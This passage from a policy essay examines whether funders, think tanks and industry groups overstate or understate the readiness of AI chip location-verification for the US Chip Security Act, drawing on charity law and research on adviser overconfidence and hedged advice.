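Green-Lowe has nearly the opposite complaint about funders, that they pay for too much research and too little persuasion. In 2025 he used public websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the people working on AI governance in the United States. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates:

202.5 ÷ 55.75 ≈ 3.6 researchers per advocate

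Green-Lowe left out CAIP's ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs soon. If all ten counted as advocates, the ratio would fall to about 3.1. He wanted funders to support advocacy, and others can't easily check his count because he did not publish his list of names. Even so, the two groups would be equal only if he had missed well over a hundred advocates.

A former CAIP staff member estimated from public grant records, with 90% confidence, that 1% to 15% of AI safety spending goes to direct advocacy. If funders mainly wanted bills passed, they would probably pay more people to work on passing them.

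But the ratio reflects job titles more than what people do. Green-Lowe counted policy analysts as researchers, though some of them also brief officials. He adjusted for this by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professional advocates, which still left almost three researchers per advocate. The ratio also doesn't show whether funders favour researchers who promise early deployment. A shortage of advocates might even make overstatement worse, because fewer than 60 advocates would have to condense the work of about 200 researchers for Congress.

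CAIP ran out of money and closed in 2025, despite its meetings, endorsements and model bills. This is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which funders pay for whatever they can count. The former staff member attributed the closure to CAIP hiring too quickly, lacking technical expertise, and losing two members of its founding team early after disagreements about its direction.

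The same person also thought funders set too high a bar for advocacy, partly out of fear that advocacy could make AI a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. A funder with that fear has good reason to avoid advocates who exaggerate. But the former staff member also complained that funders favour groups with immediate, concrete outputs, which is what the hypothesis predicts. One closure with so many possible causes can't show which preference mattered more.

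SFF had supported CAIP and has also supported the CAIS Action Fund, which made the strongest public claim about location verification. A group that overstates a mechanism's readiness can therefore have a funder that, in other grant rounds, pays people to question the same kind of technology. The support does not show that SFF wanted the claim or knew about it.

### What American charity law allows

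Tax law is part of the reason that funders find research easier to support. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code can receive tax-deductible donations, but lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. Many charities can choose a numerical limit instead. They may spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 of their yearly charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next and 5% of the remainder, with a ceiling of $1 million. For a think tank that spends $3 million a year, the limit is:

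$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $75,000 = $300,000

A section 501(c)(4) group can make lobbying its main activity, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts, and many foundations cannot or will not fund it.

As Green-Lowe reminded researchers, a charity can publish an argument for a policy without it counting as lobbying if it gives a "full and fair exposition" of the facts. This exception covers even a study of a particular bill, as long as the study doesn't directly urge readers to act, for example by calling their senators. A charity therefore has a legal reason to state the doubts about a policy it supports.

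The same law may lead other organisations to make the confident claims. Some charities have a separate lobbying arm, as the Center for AI Safety does in the CAIS Action Fund. A lobbying arm can argue for a bill without relying on the exception for studies, so this rule gives it no reason to include the doubts. A charity's researchers may therefore publish a careful paper while their colleagues publish a campaign page that omits the paper's conditions. This can happen without anyone lying, and a busy congressional office may read only the campaign page.

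### Companies that could sell the tracking

Companies that sell location services have a more direct interest, because a legal requirement could bring them customers even if it caught few smugglers. GeoComply checks users' locations for businesses such as Amazon Prime Video, the betting company FanDuel and the BBC. In February 2026, it and the American Security Fund, a 501(c)(4) group, published *The Chip Security Act*, a report urging Congress to pass the bill of the same name. The last page describes GeoComply's business, but the report never mentions that the bill could bring the company work.

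GeoComply and the American Security Fund described a chip's private key as "unextractable" and called it "physically impossible" to fake a shorter distance between a chip and a server. The second claim depends on the first, since a copied key would defeat the timing check, but they cited no test of the key. They acknowledged that indirect cables, congestion and data-centre equipment distort the timing, but expected a "well-designed system" to deal with these problems and to detect complex spoofing.

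They also pointed out that the Treasury Department's sanctions office recommends geolocation to companies that provide financial services online. This is a precedent for using location in national security rules, but the task is easier because a bank checking where a customer logs in does not face a smuggler who can take the device to a laboratory.

In June 2026, GeoComply and five other companies that track shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reports that the six companies predicted "increased sales" and "faster export approvals" for chip companies, whose trade association opposed the bill.

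These companies can have a financial interest and still be right. GeoComply presumably knows a good deal about people who fake their location to place a bet or watch a programme, and few think tanks have that experience. Nvidia had already presented Fleet Intelligence when GeoComply's report came out, so the report was right that the technology existed. The bill also didn't guarantee GeoComply any business, since exporters might use inspections or company attestations instead, and Nvidia ran its own servers. The report's weak point was its claim about the key, which concerned the step that nobody had tested.

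Philanthropic grants can create similar commercial interests. Longview welcomed applications from organisations that could provide location verification as a service, and both Longview and SFF were willing to fund companies without taking a share in them. A company that builds a prototype with such a grant may later profit if the technology becomes mandatory. Its engineers will probably know the prototype's weaknesses best, but they will have a reason to play them down.

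## Competition among think tanks and with industry lobbyists

GeoComply and its allies compete for customers, while think tanks and advocacy groups, which mostly have nothing to sell, compete for the attention of a few people in Congress. Trade associations give the same people the opposite message. This rivalry can distort what legislators hear about a mechanism, but it also gives rivals a reason to catch each other's mistakes.

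### What policy organisations compete for

In *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004), the political scientist Andrew Rich reported that the number of American think tanks grew from fewer than 70 in 1970 to more than 300 by the turn of the century. He drew on 135 interviews, a survey of congressional staff and journalists, and case studies of debates over health care, telecommunications and tax. He found that many policy experts now behaved like advocates and marketed their work, whereas Kingdon had described them as working on technical details at some distance from the political fight.

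One of Rich's examples is the American welfare law due for renewal in 2002. In the months beforehand, four think tanks each published studies of how welfare affected marriage, and promoted them with briefings, press releases and conferences. Between January and April 2002, the Washington Post referred to the four think tanks a dozen times in connection with welfare reform. It referred only twice to Harvard, Princeton, Berkeley and the University of Wisconsin combined, though all had well-known scholars of the subject. Rich called this a crude indication, but it shows that promotion can win press coverage.

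Think tanks compete for time with congressional staff, invitations to testify, newspaper quotations and credit for a bill. They need these more than a trade union does because they have no voters to offer a legislator, a point made in *Getting the message across*, a study of their influence in Congress. Newcomers also start far behind established think tanks. The Wilson Quarterly's *Wonk If You Love Policy* summarises research by Rich and R. Kent Weaver on how six national newspapers covered 51 think tanks. In five of the newspapers, the Brookings Institution, the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute together received a third or more of the mentions.

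It is less clear that exaggeration helps a newcomer catch up. *The Politics of Expertise in Congress and the News Media* (Rich, 2001) examined how often 66 think tanks appeared in congressional testimony and three newspapers from 1991 to 1995. Those with a reputation for credibility appeared more often, and in more substantive roles, than ideological ones that concentrated on marketing. But staff and journalists favoured the credible groups only slightly, and mainly when they wanted guidance. They relied more on the groups that concentrated on marketing when they wanted to build support for an idea, in a staged hearing or on an editorial page.

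Groups may therefore gain more from sounding confident after a bill is introduced than before. While staff are still choosing a policy, a careful group has a small advantage. Once a member of Congress has introduced a bill, that member needs people to defend it, and a witness with a list of open questions is less useful. Consistent with this pattern, the CAIS Action Fund called location verification "proven technology" after the Chip Security Act had been introduced, although by then the Fund could also point to a working prototype.

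### Rivals in AI chip policy

Several think tanks had entered AI chip policy before the bill existed. In January 2024, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) each published a report proposing controls built into chips. RAND called these "hardware-enabled governance mechanisms" and CNAS called them "on-chip governance mechanisms", according to a critical article by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy organisation. One of RAND's ideas was to limit which other chips a chip could communicate with, which would make it harder to assemble a large cluster. The two reports overlapped a good deal. The groups may have used different terms because each wanted its own, or simply because they were writing at the same time.

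Readiness had become a selling point by the time Semiconductor Engineering published *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. In the article, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress said that location verification excited people because it was "a low-lift intervention", while other proposals for securing chips would need more research and might not be feasible soon. Ansari's later grades support that ranking. Burga also said that location verification created few downsides, but that claim is harder to support while nobody has tested how easily a smuggler could cheat it.

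However, Burga was comparing mechanisms and did not criticise another organisation's work. The same article cites the Center for a New American Security and IAPS more as allies of the Institute for Progress than as competitors. Groups may compete in private for funding or a sponsor's attention, but nobody has published evidence that this made any of them overstate a mechanism's readiness. The case for such an effect rests on experiments with advisers in other settings.

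### Advisers who compete for clients

In the most relevant experiments, Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore asked volunteers to sell advice to other volunteers (*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, 2011). Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reproduces New Scientist's report of what appears to be the first of the three experiments, which Moore described at a conference in 2009. Buyers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weight from photographs. In each of eight rounds, a buyer chose one of four advisers after seeing how confident each was, but not which weight they favoured. The advisers assigned percentages to weight ranges. In an example from the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, an adviser might put a 70% chance on 170–179 pounds and spread the rest over other ranges.

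The more confident advisers sold more advice from the start, and over the eight rounds the advisers' answers became narrower. Buyers learned to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence had a larger effect. When each buyer could only take or refuse a single adviser's advice, the answers no longer narrowed. Even then, the advisers were overconfident, and their overconfidence helped them sell. Competition made this tendency worse, and Radzevick and Moore found the same when the advisers differed in quality.

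Accuracy did not rise as much as confidence, which widened overconfidence, the gap between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. To take invented figures, suppose an adviser is right 60% of the time and claims to be 70% sure. If competition leads the adviser to claim 90% and accuracy stays the same, the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 30.

The advisers may have come to believe their own figures, or they may have inflated them to win customers. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite recent research suggesting that some advisers knowingly overstate their confidence because they expect to benefit. Van Zant (2021) calls this "strategic overconfidence" and defines it as advisers deliberately expressing more confidence than people who make the same judgement privately.

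Advisers who are being ignored may have the most reason to exaggerate. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (2017), 120 participants advised a client on whether a coin was in a black or a white urn, after seeing a grid of black and white squares that showed how likely each was. They overstated their confidence on average, and did so more when the client was ignoring them. The overall effect was large, at 1.56 standard deviations, while the increase when they were ignored was much smaller, at about 0.28 by the same measure. If think tanks behave similarly, a group that no committee consults will be slightly more tempted to exaggerate than one that testifies every month.

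These experiments can't show how large the effect is in Washington. A think tank's staff may deal with the same office for years, so they have more to lose from a false claim than a volunteer who plays eight rounds. But the buyers in the weight experiment learned of mistakes within minutes and still preferred confidence, while a legislator may wait years to learn whether a mechanism works. Moore thought it was often sensible to follow the most confident adviser, because people who know more tend to give more precise answers.

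### How honest competition can still mislead

Competition can produce an overstated claim even if every competitor reports honestly. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that if someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated. This happens even when the estimates are right on average, because an option is more likely to be picked if its value was overestimated.

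Suppose that ten groups each propose a chip mechanism, and that all ten are equally feasible, with a true score of 50 out of 100. Each group estimates its own mechanism's score honestly, with a standard error of 10, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between 40 and 60. A legislator picks the proposal with the highest estimate. The highest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true score:

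50 + 1.54 × 10 ≈ 65

The legislator expects a 65 and gets a 50. With three proposals, the winning estimate would average between 58 and 59, and with 20, about 69. Adding competitors therefore inflates the winning claim further, though each one adds less than the one before.

The effect shrinks when some proposals really are better than others. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with different true values, and later published corrected results (Smith and Winkler 2007). On the scale used here, if the true scores are 40, 50 and 60, the legislator picks the best proposal 73% of the time, and the winning estimate is on average 5.4 points too high. If the scores are 20, 50 and 80, the legislator picks the best proposal 98% of the time, and the average excess is only 0.7 points.

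Location verification probably resembles the case with widely spaced scores. It needed no new chip, while some other mechanisms still needed basic research, and Nvidia turned it into a product within months. Its lead was therefore mostly real. The curse is more likely to mislead someone choosing between options with similar scores, such as several ways of protecting a chip's key.

A legislator can correct for the curse by moving an unusually high estimate back towards the average of the group. A 2026 post on a statistics blog, also called *The optimizer’s curse*, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a method that makes this adjustment according to how much the options really differ and how noisy the estimates are. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 10, the same as the error, the legislator should halve the distance from the average:

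50 + ½ × (65 − 50) = 57.5

To do this, the legislator needs to know about the other nine estimates, but a congressional office may hear only from the group with the highest one.

The curse also makes it harder to tell whether competition has made people exaggerate. If the winning group's estimate turns out too high but the ten estimates were right on average, selection is enough to explain the error. If the ten were too high on average, the groups shared a bias, which might come from competition or from enthusiasm for their subject. Nobody has collected the estimates for chip mechanisms needed to make this comparison.

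### Why companies call a mechanism untested

A company that faces a mandate has the opposite incentive. If complying would cost it $100 million a year and Congress agrees to study the mechanism for two years first, the company saves $200 million whatever the study finds. It would save just as much if it believed the mechanism worked, so its request for a study is weak evidence of what its engineers think. The CAIS Action Fund adds that chipmakers earn money on every chip they sell, including those that smugglers later divert. It quotes David Sacks, described as the White House's AI czar, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" because smuggling is profitable.

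Companies that call a mechanism untested may be right even if they have an incentive to say so, and advocates have incentives too. But the objection is easy to make, because almost any new mechanism is untested at some step of the readiness scale. An opponent can ask for a pilot after a laboratory demonstration, then for a worldwide trial after the pilot. Each request may be reasonable, but a company that only wants delay can keep making them.

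TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, wrote that location tracking was "largely untested at scale". It wanted experts to assess the methods through a standards process before Congress wrote any into law, and preferred stronger enforcement and closer work with allied governments in the meantime. A standards process could expose real faults, such as in how different makers' chips respond to the same server. But chip companies would probably supply many of the experts, and TechNet proposed no deadline, which makes its proposal harder to distinguish from a request for delay.

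Some of the industry's objections concerned a harder task than the one in the bill, just as an advocate's claim can rely on success at an easier one. TechNet objected that "continuous geolocation verification" needs a constant network connection, which many secure data centres lack on purpose. Drafts of the bill from July 2025 onwards accepted inspections for sites without a connection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law called delay-based methods "often unreliable for pinpointing precise locations", but a regulator mainly needs to know which country a chip is in. The Center also wrote that chips would need additional components, although the original bill allowed a software solution.

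Engineers without a position on the bill can add to the confusion by describing a different design. Scott Best of Rambus, which sells security processors, told Semiconductor Engineering that the owner of a private data centre could set up fake Google servers, and a chip that timed its own distance from them would wrongly calculate that it was close to the real ones. He proposed that the chip check the servers' identity. The attack is a real problem for a chip that works out its own location, but in the IAPS design a trusted landmark does the timing, so fake servers would not help the owner. A reader told only that pings are easy to spoof would not know which design the warning applied to.

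Some of the critics' other objections were valid and did not depend on whether the technology was ready. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law pointed out that a server in Singapore might belong to a large American cloud company or to a Chinese shell company that was training an AI model on it. Even a perfect location check would give the same result for both. TechNet warned that allied governments might see the checks as American monitoring of systems on their territory and respond by restricting American hardware.

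### The catch-22

The main dispute about testing is whether the mechanisms must be proven at global scale before any mandate. Trade associations demand this proof, and the CAIS Action Fund called their demand a catch-22.

Nvidia has since deployed Fleet Intelligence without a mandate, so the demand was not impossible to meet. But Nvidia did this while Congress was considering a mandate, and it might not have done so otherwise. Chipmakers can also decide how quickly to reach "global scale". If Congress had accepted the condition, the companies it wanted to regulate could have postponed the regulation by holding back deployment.

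The associations had a good reason to ask about scale, because a small error rate produces many false alarms across a large number of chips. Suppose that there are a million exported chips, that smugglers have diverted 10,000 of them, and that pings detect 80% of those. If pings also raise a false alarm for 0.5% of the 990,000 honest chips, the result is:

8,000 real alarms and 4,950 false ones, so 62% of alarms are real

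With a false alarm rate of 5%, there would be 49,500 false alarms, and only 14% of all alarms would be real. Inspectors could work well with the first system, but with this one they would spend most of their time on false alarms. These numbers are invented, but a demonstration on a handful of H100s could not have shown which case was closer to the truth.

A trial of 10,000 compliant chips, rather than a million, could measure the false alarm rate precisely enough to decide whether the system is useful. If the true rate were 0.5%, the trial would produce about 50 alarms. Chance alone would usually keep the count between 36 and 64, which would put the estimated rate between 0.36% and 0.64%. The main difficulty is that chips in one building share a network connection, so the system's results for them tend to be right or wrong together. The number of sites would therefore matter more than the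 number of chips, and a good trial would include some sites in countries with poor internet routes.

The industry was right that a laboratory prototype left an important question open, but global deployment was not the only way to answer it. The Fund was also right that the condition as written gave companies a veto. A law could have required the test the industry wanted without letting companies decide when it would end, by ordering a trial at, say, 200 sites within a year and stating in advance which false alarm rate would stop the mandate.

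### Whether rivals correct each other

Legislators often hope that hearing both sides will bring out the truth. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, analysed when this hope is justified. In their model, interested parties try to influence a decision-maker with information that the decision-maker can verify, so they can leave facts out but cannot successfully invent them.

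Even one interested party may be enough to reveal the facts if the decision-maker is well informed about the issue and the party's aims, and knows how to interpret silence. For example, a chipmaker might oppose a location-verification mandate and test how much it costs to fake a chip's location. If faking it is cheap, the company will publish the result, because this would probably defeat the mandate. A sceptical legislator can therefore infer from silence that the cost is moderate or high. A company that found a moderate cost would then also publish, so that nobody assumed the cost was high. Only a company that found a high cost would stay silent, so the legislator could infer from silence that faking a location is expensive.

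A less sophisticated decision-maker can still learn the truth if the parties' interests are so opposed that any fact about the mechanism helps one side, because that side will reveal it. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can also make up for a lack of sophistication when the decision-maker wants to advance the parties' own welfare. In other cases, competition is not generally enough, and the decision-maker also needs to be sceptical.

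The debate over chips met these conditions when the evidence was public. For instance, when sceptics said that location verification would take years of chip redesign, James Petrie could answer them from Nvidia's documentation. Critics also exposed a weakness in the advocates' case when the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law noted that the original Senate bill ordered a study of ways to disable smuggled chips. The critics' fear of a kill switch therefore had some basis in the text, though advocates could reply that the bill ordered only a study and did not require a kill switch.

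The conditions fail when only one side has the evidence. Nvidia designs the chips, writes the firmware, keeps the sales records and runs the servers for Fleet Intelligence, so it is best placed to know how often the tool reports a legitimately held chip as being in the wrong country. A low error rate would help the advocates, but they don't have the figure to publish. Private claims, such as those Nvidia's lobbyists reportedly made to congressional offices, are also a problem because rivals don't hear them and so can't correct them.

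Both sides may also have reasons to avoid testing whether a smuggler could cheaply copy a chip's key. A public demonstration that this was possible would deprive advocates of their best argument for pings. It would give Nvidia an argument against the mandate, but it could also drive away customers, because Nvidia sells its chips' ability to prove their identity as a security feature for confidential computing. These incentives may help explain the lack of published attempts to extract a key. Legislators should also be careful about interpreting Nvidia's silence, since the company may have found that copying a key was expensive, found a weakness it wanted to hide, or never run the test.

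Few legislators or their staff can judge whether a chip or compute governance mechanism is ready to deploy. In an interview, the political scientist E. J. Fagan argued that partisan think tanks have replaced non-partisan expertise that Congress used to rely on (Grossmann, 2024, *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*). The Chip Security Act had support from both parties, so partisanship probably did less harm here than on other issues. *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that confident advisers received low credibility ratings when they were inaccurate, but that penalty depends on someone being able to check their accuracy.

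Congress could obtain some of the missing evidence by requiring chipmakers to report their error rates to the Commerce Department and to let outside testers examine how the chips store their keys. Independent researchers could do some of this testing without Nvidia's permission. The CAIS Action Fund's figures for smuggling in 2024 imply a price of about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, so a research team with a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars could buy one and try to extract its key.

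## Are hedged proposals ignored?

An adviser could agree that a mechanism is only a prototype and still defend calling it ready by arguing that legislators ignore hedged proposals. A hedged proposal states limits on its claims, such as a probability, a condition or an untested assumption. If legislators do ignore such proposals, hedging honestly will not improve the law, and careful advisers will lose influence to careless ones.

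### The case for leaving the hedges out

Officials give most proposals very little time. Green-Lowe put the figure at 20 or 30 minutes a year for a congressional staff member. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the AI safety think tank CeSIA, describes a similar problem in Europe. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The essay also cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and its author expects a single half-hour with a minister's chief of staff to achieve almost nothing. An adviser who gets only one such meeting has little time to discuss what might go wrong.

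Opponents of a proposal can use its caveats to argue for delay. If a supporter of the Chip Security Act writes that nobody has tested location verification against a determined smuggler, a trade association can quote the sentence as a reason to wait. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that postponing action for lack of "enough" evidence could leave policymakers unable to act when they need to. It quotes the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who noted that early studies of global warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had detected it.

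A proposal that ends by asking for further research also gives a lawmaker nothing to sponsor or vote for. Green-Lowe told researchers that nothing required them to "drown every opinion you offer in a sea of 'maybe' and 'could'". He thought that an organisation too timid to express firm opinions was failing in its obligations to the public. He wanted well-informed opinions, not false ones. But another adviser could extend his reasoning and decide that dropping a few caveats might be justified to get a mechanism enacted if it would probably reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

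This defence of overstatement holds only if hedging makes officials less likely to take up a proposal, the loss is large, and overstating is the only way to avoid it. If an accurate claim could win the same attention, the defence would fail no matter how busy legislators are.

### Manski and "incredible certitude"

Economists who advise governments have long argued about the same question. Charles Manski's *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) uses "incredible certitude" to describe policy predictions that analysts state with more confidence than their data and assumptions can support. Without more data, an analyst can reach a stronger conclusion only by making stronger assumptions, which are less credible. For instance, an analyst who says that a timed reply locates the chip, and not just its key, has to assume that nobody has copied the key.

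Manski listed six practices that produce incredible certitude, and at least two of them occur in the debate over chips. One is "wishful extrapolation", in which an analyst uses untenable assumptions to extend a finding to a new setting. An adviser would be doing this if they promised that location checks would be as accurate everywhere as they are on dense European networks. Another is "dueling certitudes", or contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. For example, the CAIS Action Fund called location verification "proven technology", while the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's mandates "potentially infeasible". *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) finds the same practices in American arguments about climate change.

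His main example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress. In March 2010 its director told the Speaker of the House that the Affordable Care Act and a companion bill would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The 25-page letter gave no margin of error, yet the economist Alan Auerbach had written that for many tax estimates an analyst could honestly report half or twice the number. For the second decade, the letter gave only "a broad range", from a quarter to a half of one percent of GDP. Congress passed the legislation that month despite the range, although members may have been looking only at the ten-year figure.

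Manski also recorded how his colleagues justified the practice. When Manski presented his early work on ranges in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." In another story, which Manski thought might be apocryphal, an economist offered President Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number."

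Manski disputes the claim that policymakers are mentally unable to cope with uncertainty. In 2011 he wrote that most people make sensible probabilistic predictions when researchers ask for them, and that he saw no reason to think policymakers less capable. He looked for evidence to the contrary when writing his 2018 working paper, *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*. Clinical psychologists recognise an "intolerance of uncertainty", but they associate it with generalised anxiety disorder, which affects between 3% and 7% of people over a lifetime. Manski concluded that the trait was too rare to justify false precision for everyone else.

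This is a good answer to the claim that officials can't understand a range, but officials may understand a range and still prefer a witness who doesn't give one. Some of Manski's own material suggests this. A former CBO director told him in 2010 that he expected Congress to be highly displeased if the office expressed uncertainty in its official estimates. The economist Oskar Morgenstern wrote in 1963 that Congress had more than once threatened a statistical agency's funding when it suspected that the agency's figures were not perfectly accurate. These are recollections and expectations rather than measurements, but they come from people who knew the institutions.

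### When false certainty is a harmless shortcut

Manski also considered whether certitude could be useful simply because it saves effort. A decision-maker could pick one assumption and act as if it were true, instead of weighing every possibility. Manski worked out the largest loss this shortcut could cause.

Suppose that every outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and that the assumption is true with probability *p*. If it is true, the best option is worth *a* and the runner-up is worth *b*. The worst case for the shortcut is that whenever the assumption is false, the chosen option is worth 0 and the runner-up is worth 1. So the most that a full analysis could gain is:

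(*p* × *b* + (1 − *p*)) − *p* × *a*

Take the assumption that no smuggler can cheaply copy a chip's key. If it is true, let a mandate for timed pings be worth 1 and a programme of inspections 0.8. These values are invented. If the assumption has a 60% chance of being true, the possible gain is:

(0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4) − 0.6 × 1 = 0.28

This is more than a quarter of the scale, so a legislator would have good reason to find out more. At 90% the result is −0.08. A negative result means a full analysis could not improve on the choice, so treating the assumption as certain would do no harm. The result turns negative at about 83%. A confident claim is therefore a reasonable simplification when the assumption behind it is very likely true, or when the alternatives are much worse. Nobody has published the tests that would show whether this holds for the chip's key.

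Manski also pointed out that a society that acts as if it already knows the answer to a question would not fund research on it. The CAIS Action Fund reasoned this way when it dismissed further study of location verification as "unnecessary delay". Manski concluded in the published version, *The lure of incredible certitude* (2020), that scientists' expressions of incredible certitude have practical appeal in certain limited contexts at most.

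### How audiences react to uncertain advice

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) provides the best experimental support for the case for confidence. In its three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser gave the probability that each of a set of stocks would rise, 24 stocks according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, which means that about 70% of the stocks they rated 70% likely to rise did so. The other gave more extreme probabilities than their record justified. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. Stone said that people thought the more confident adviser knew more and had been right more often, even when this was untrue.

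Radzevick and Moore's buyers of advice behaved in much the same way, paying for confidence round after round. But Price and Stone's students chose between an adviser who gave cautious probabilities and one who gave bold ones, so the result doesn't show that they would have rejected an adviser just for admitting uncertainty.

A later series of experiments, reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), separated the adviser's manner from the content of the advice. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast an uncertain event. In most of the studies, they also rated the advice. They gave worse ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure" than to confident ones, but did not rate advisers lower for giving a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. In the two studies where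 participants chose between advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain.

In one exception mentioned in Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, participants disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably". In 2023 Gaertig and Simmons reported further studies in which people chose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one, people leaned more towards the adviser's forecast when it came with a confidence interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

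One possible explanation is that listeners treat both confidence and a precise range as signs of knowledge. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* fits this explanation. It reports that people who think reflectively rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more from one prediction to the next. Someone briefing Congress on 20 chip mechanisms could do this by grading them accurately, because a few would get high grades and many would get low ones.

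The type of question may also matter. Rude (2023) predicted that people would trust experts who gave ranges when the outcome depended on chance, but would prefer a single answer when an expert could in principle find out the truth. If this is right, advisers who hedge about chip security are at a disadvantage, because engineers can find out whether an attacker can extract a key. A listener might reasonably ask why the adviser hasn't found out.

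### Numbers and vague warnings

The wording of a hedge can matter more than the amount of uncertainty it describes. This was the main result of four online experiments, with 4,249 people in total, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing one statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Some saw only the estimate of 1,484,000, while others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest read that there was some uncertainty around the estimate and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

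The range had no statistically significant effect on how much people trusted the number. The verbal warning cut the average trust rating from 4.52 to 3.51 and slightly reduced trust in the people who wrote the report. Pooling all four experiments gave the following effects, in standard deviations.

| | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate with a numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
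| Estimate with an explicit verbal warning | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader who saw the range would have a 46% chance of trusting the number more than a randomly chosen reader who saw no hedge. The chance would be 35% for a reader who saw the verbal warning, and 50% if hedging had no effect.

Van der Bles and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some read that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as readers who saw only 3.9%. In an experiment on migration figures, people with negative attitudes towards immigration trusted the number less to begin with, but a hedge affected them about as much as it affected others.

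A hedge that doesn't reduce trust can also fail to convey uncertainty. Adding the word "estimated" didn't lower readers' trust, but it didn't make them think the number was less certain either. Doubling the width of the range also didn't make readers significantly more aware of uncertainty. An adviser who writes that a location check is accurate to "100 to 500 km" may therefore need to name the borders where that is too coarse.

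Some evidence suggests that numerical ranges can reduce trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths reported less general trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. But across experiments on science communication, most of the damage to credibility has come from messages in which experts disagree. Congress was already hearing conflicting claims from advocates and the chip industry, and no single adviser could have resolved the conflict by sounding more certain.

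Hedging therefore lowers uptake when an adviser seems unsure or attaches a vague warning. But most of these experiments found little or no loss when an adviser confidently gave a number with a range, and some found a gain.

### What officials do with evidence

Legislators may not react like students and newspaper readers, so the few studies of officials are especially valuable. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort and colleagues, reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, placed more value on studies with larger samples, and changed their beliefs when they heard the findings. In a separate experiment, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the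 letters.

The mayors' interest in sample size suggests that officials can care how strong the evidence is. But Hjort and colleagues did not compare a hedged briefing with a confident one. A reminder letter is also cheap and well tested, so there was little uncertainty about it. The result shows that good evidence can change a real decision, but not how officials respond when the evidence is a single prototype.

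Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville tested the effect of uncertainty more directly in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* They gave policymakers, practitioners and researchers the results of studies and measured how their beliefs changed. Policymakers responded more to good news than to bad, and gave too little weight to confidence intervals. If legislators respond the same way, an adviser who states uncertainty in numbers will lose little support, but the numbers may also fail to make legislators cautious.

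A more recent Japanese study, *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa, 2025), examined why governments adopt programmes that have weak evidence behind them. In a field experiment with 808 people, paying participants to exercise added about 1,000 steps a day, while giving to charity on their behalf had no effect. Yet 2,400 local government officials and private-sector employees greatly overestimated the charitable scheme's effect. In a further experiment, policymakers chose between hypothetical policies with different features, and cared about other outcomes as well as steps.

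These officials were already too optimistic without an adviser exaggerating, which gives advisers another reason to state the limits. Their choices also suggest that a policy can attract support for reasons other than proven effectiveness. For example, a legislator might back chip tracking partly to show firmness towards China, and a stronger claim about the technology would then do little to increase their support.

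| Study | Subjects | What the researchers recorded | Real policy decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and Stone | College students | Preferred adviser | No |
| Gaertig and Simmons (2018) | 4,806 participants in psychology studies | Ratings and choices of advisers | No |
| van der Bles and colleagues | 5,780 members of the public | Trust in a number and its source | No |
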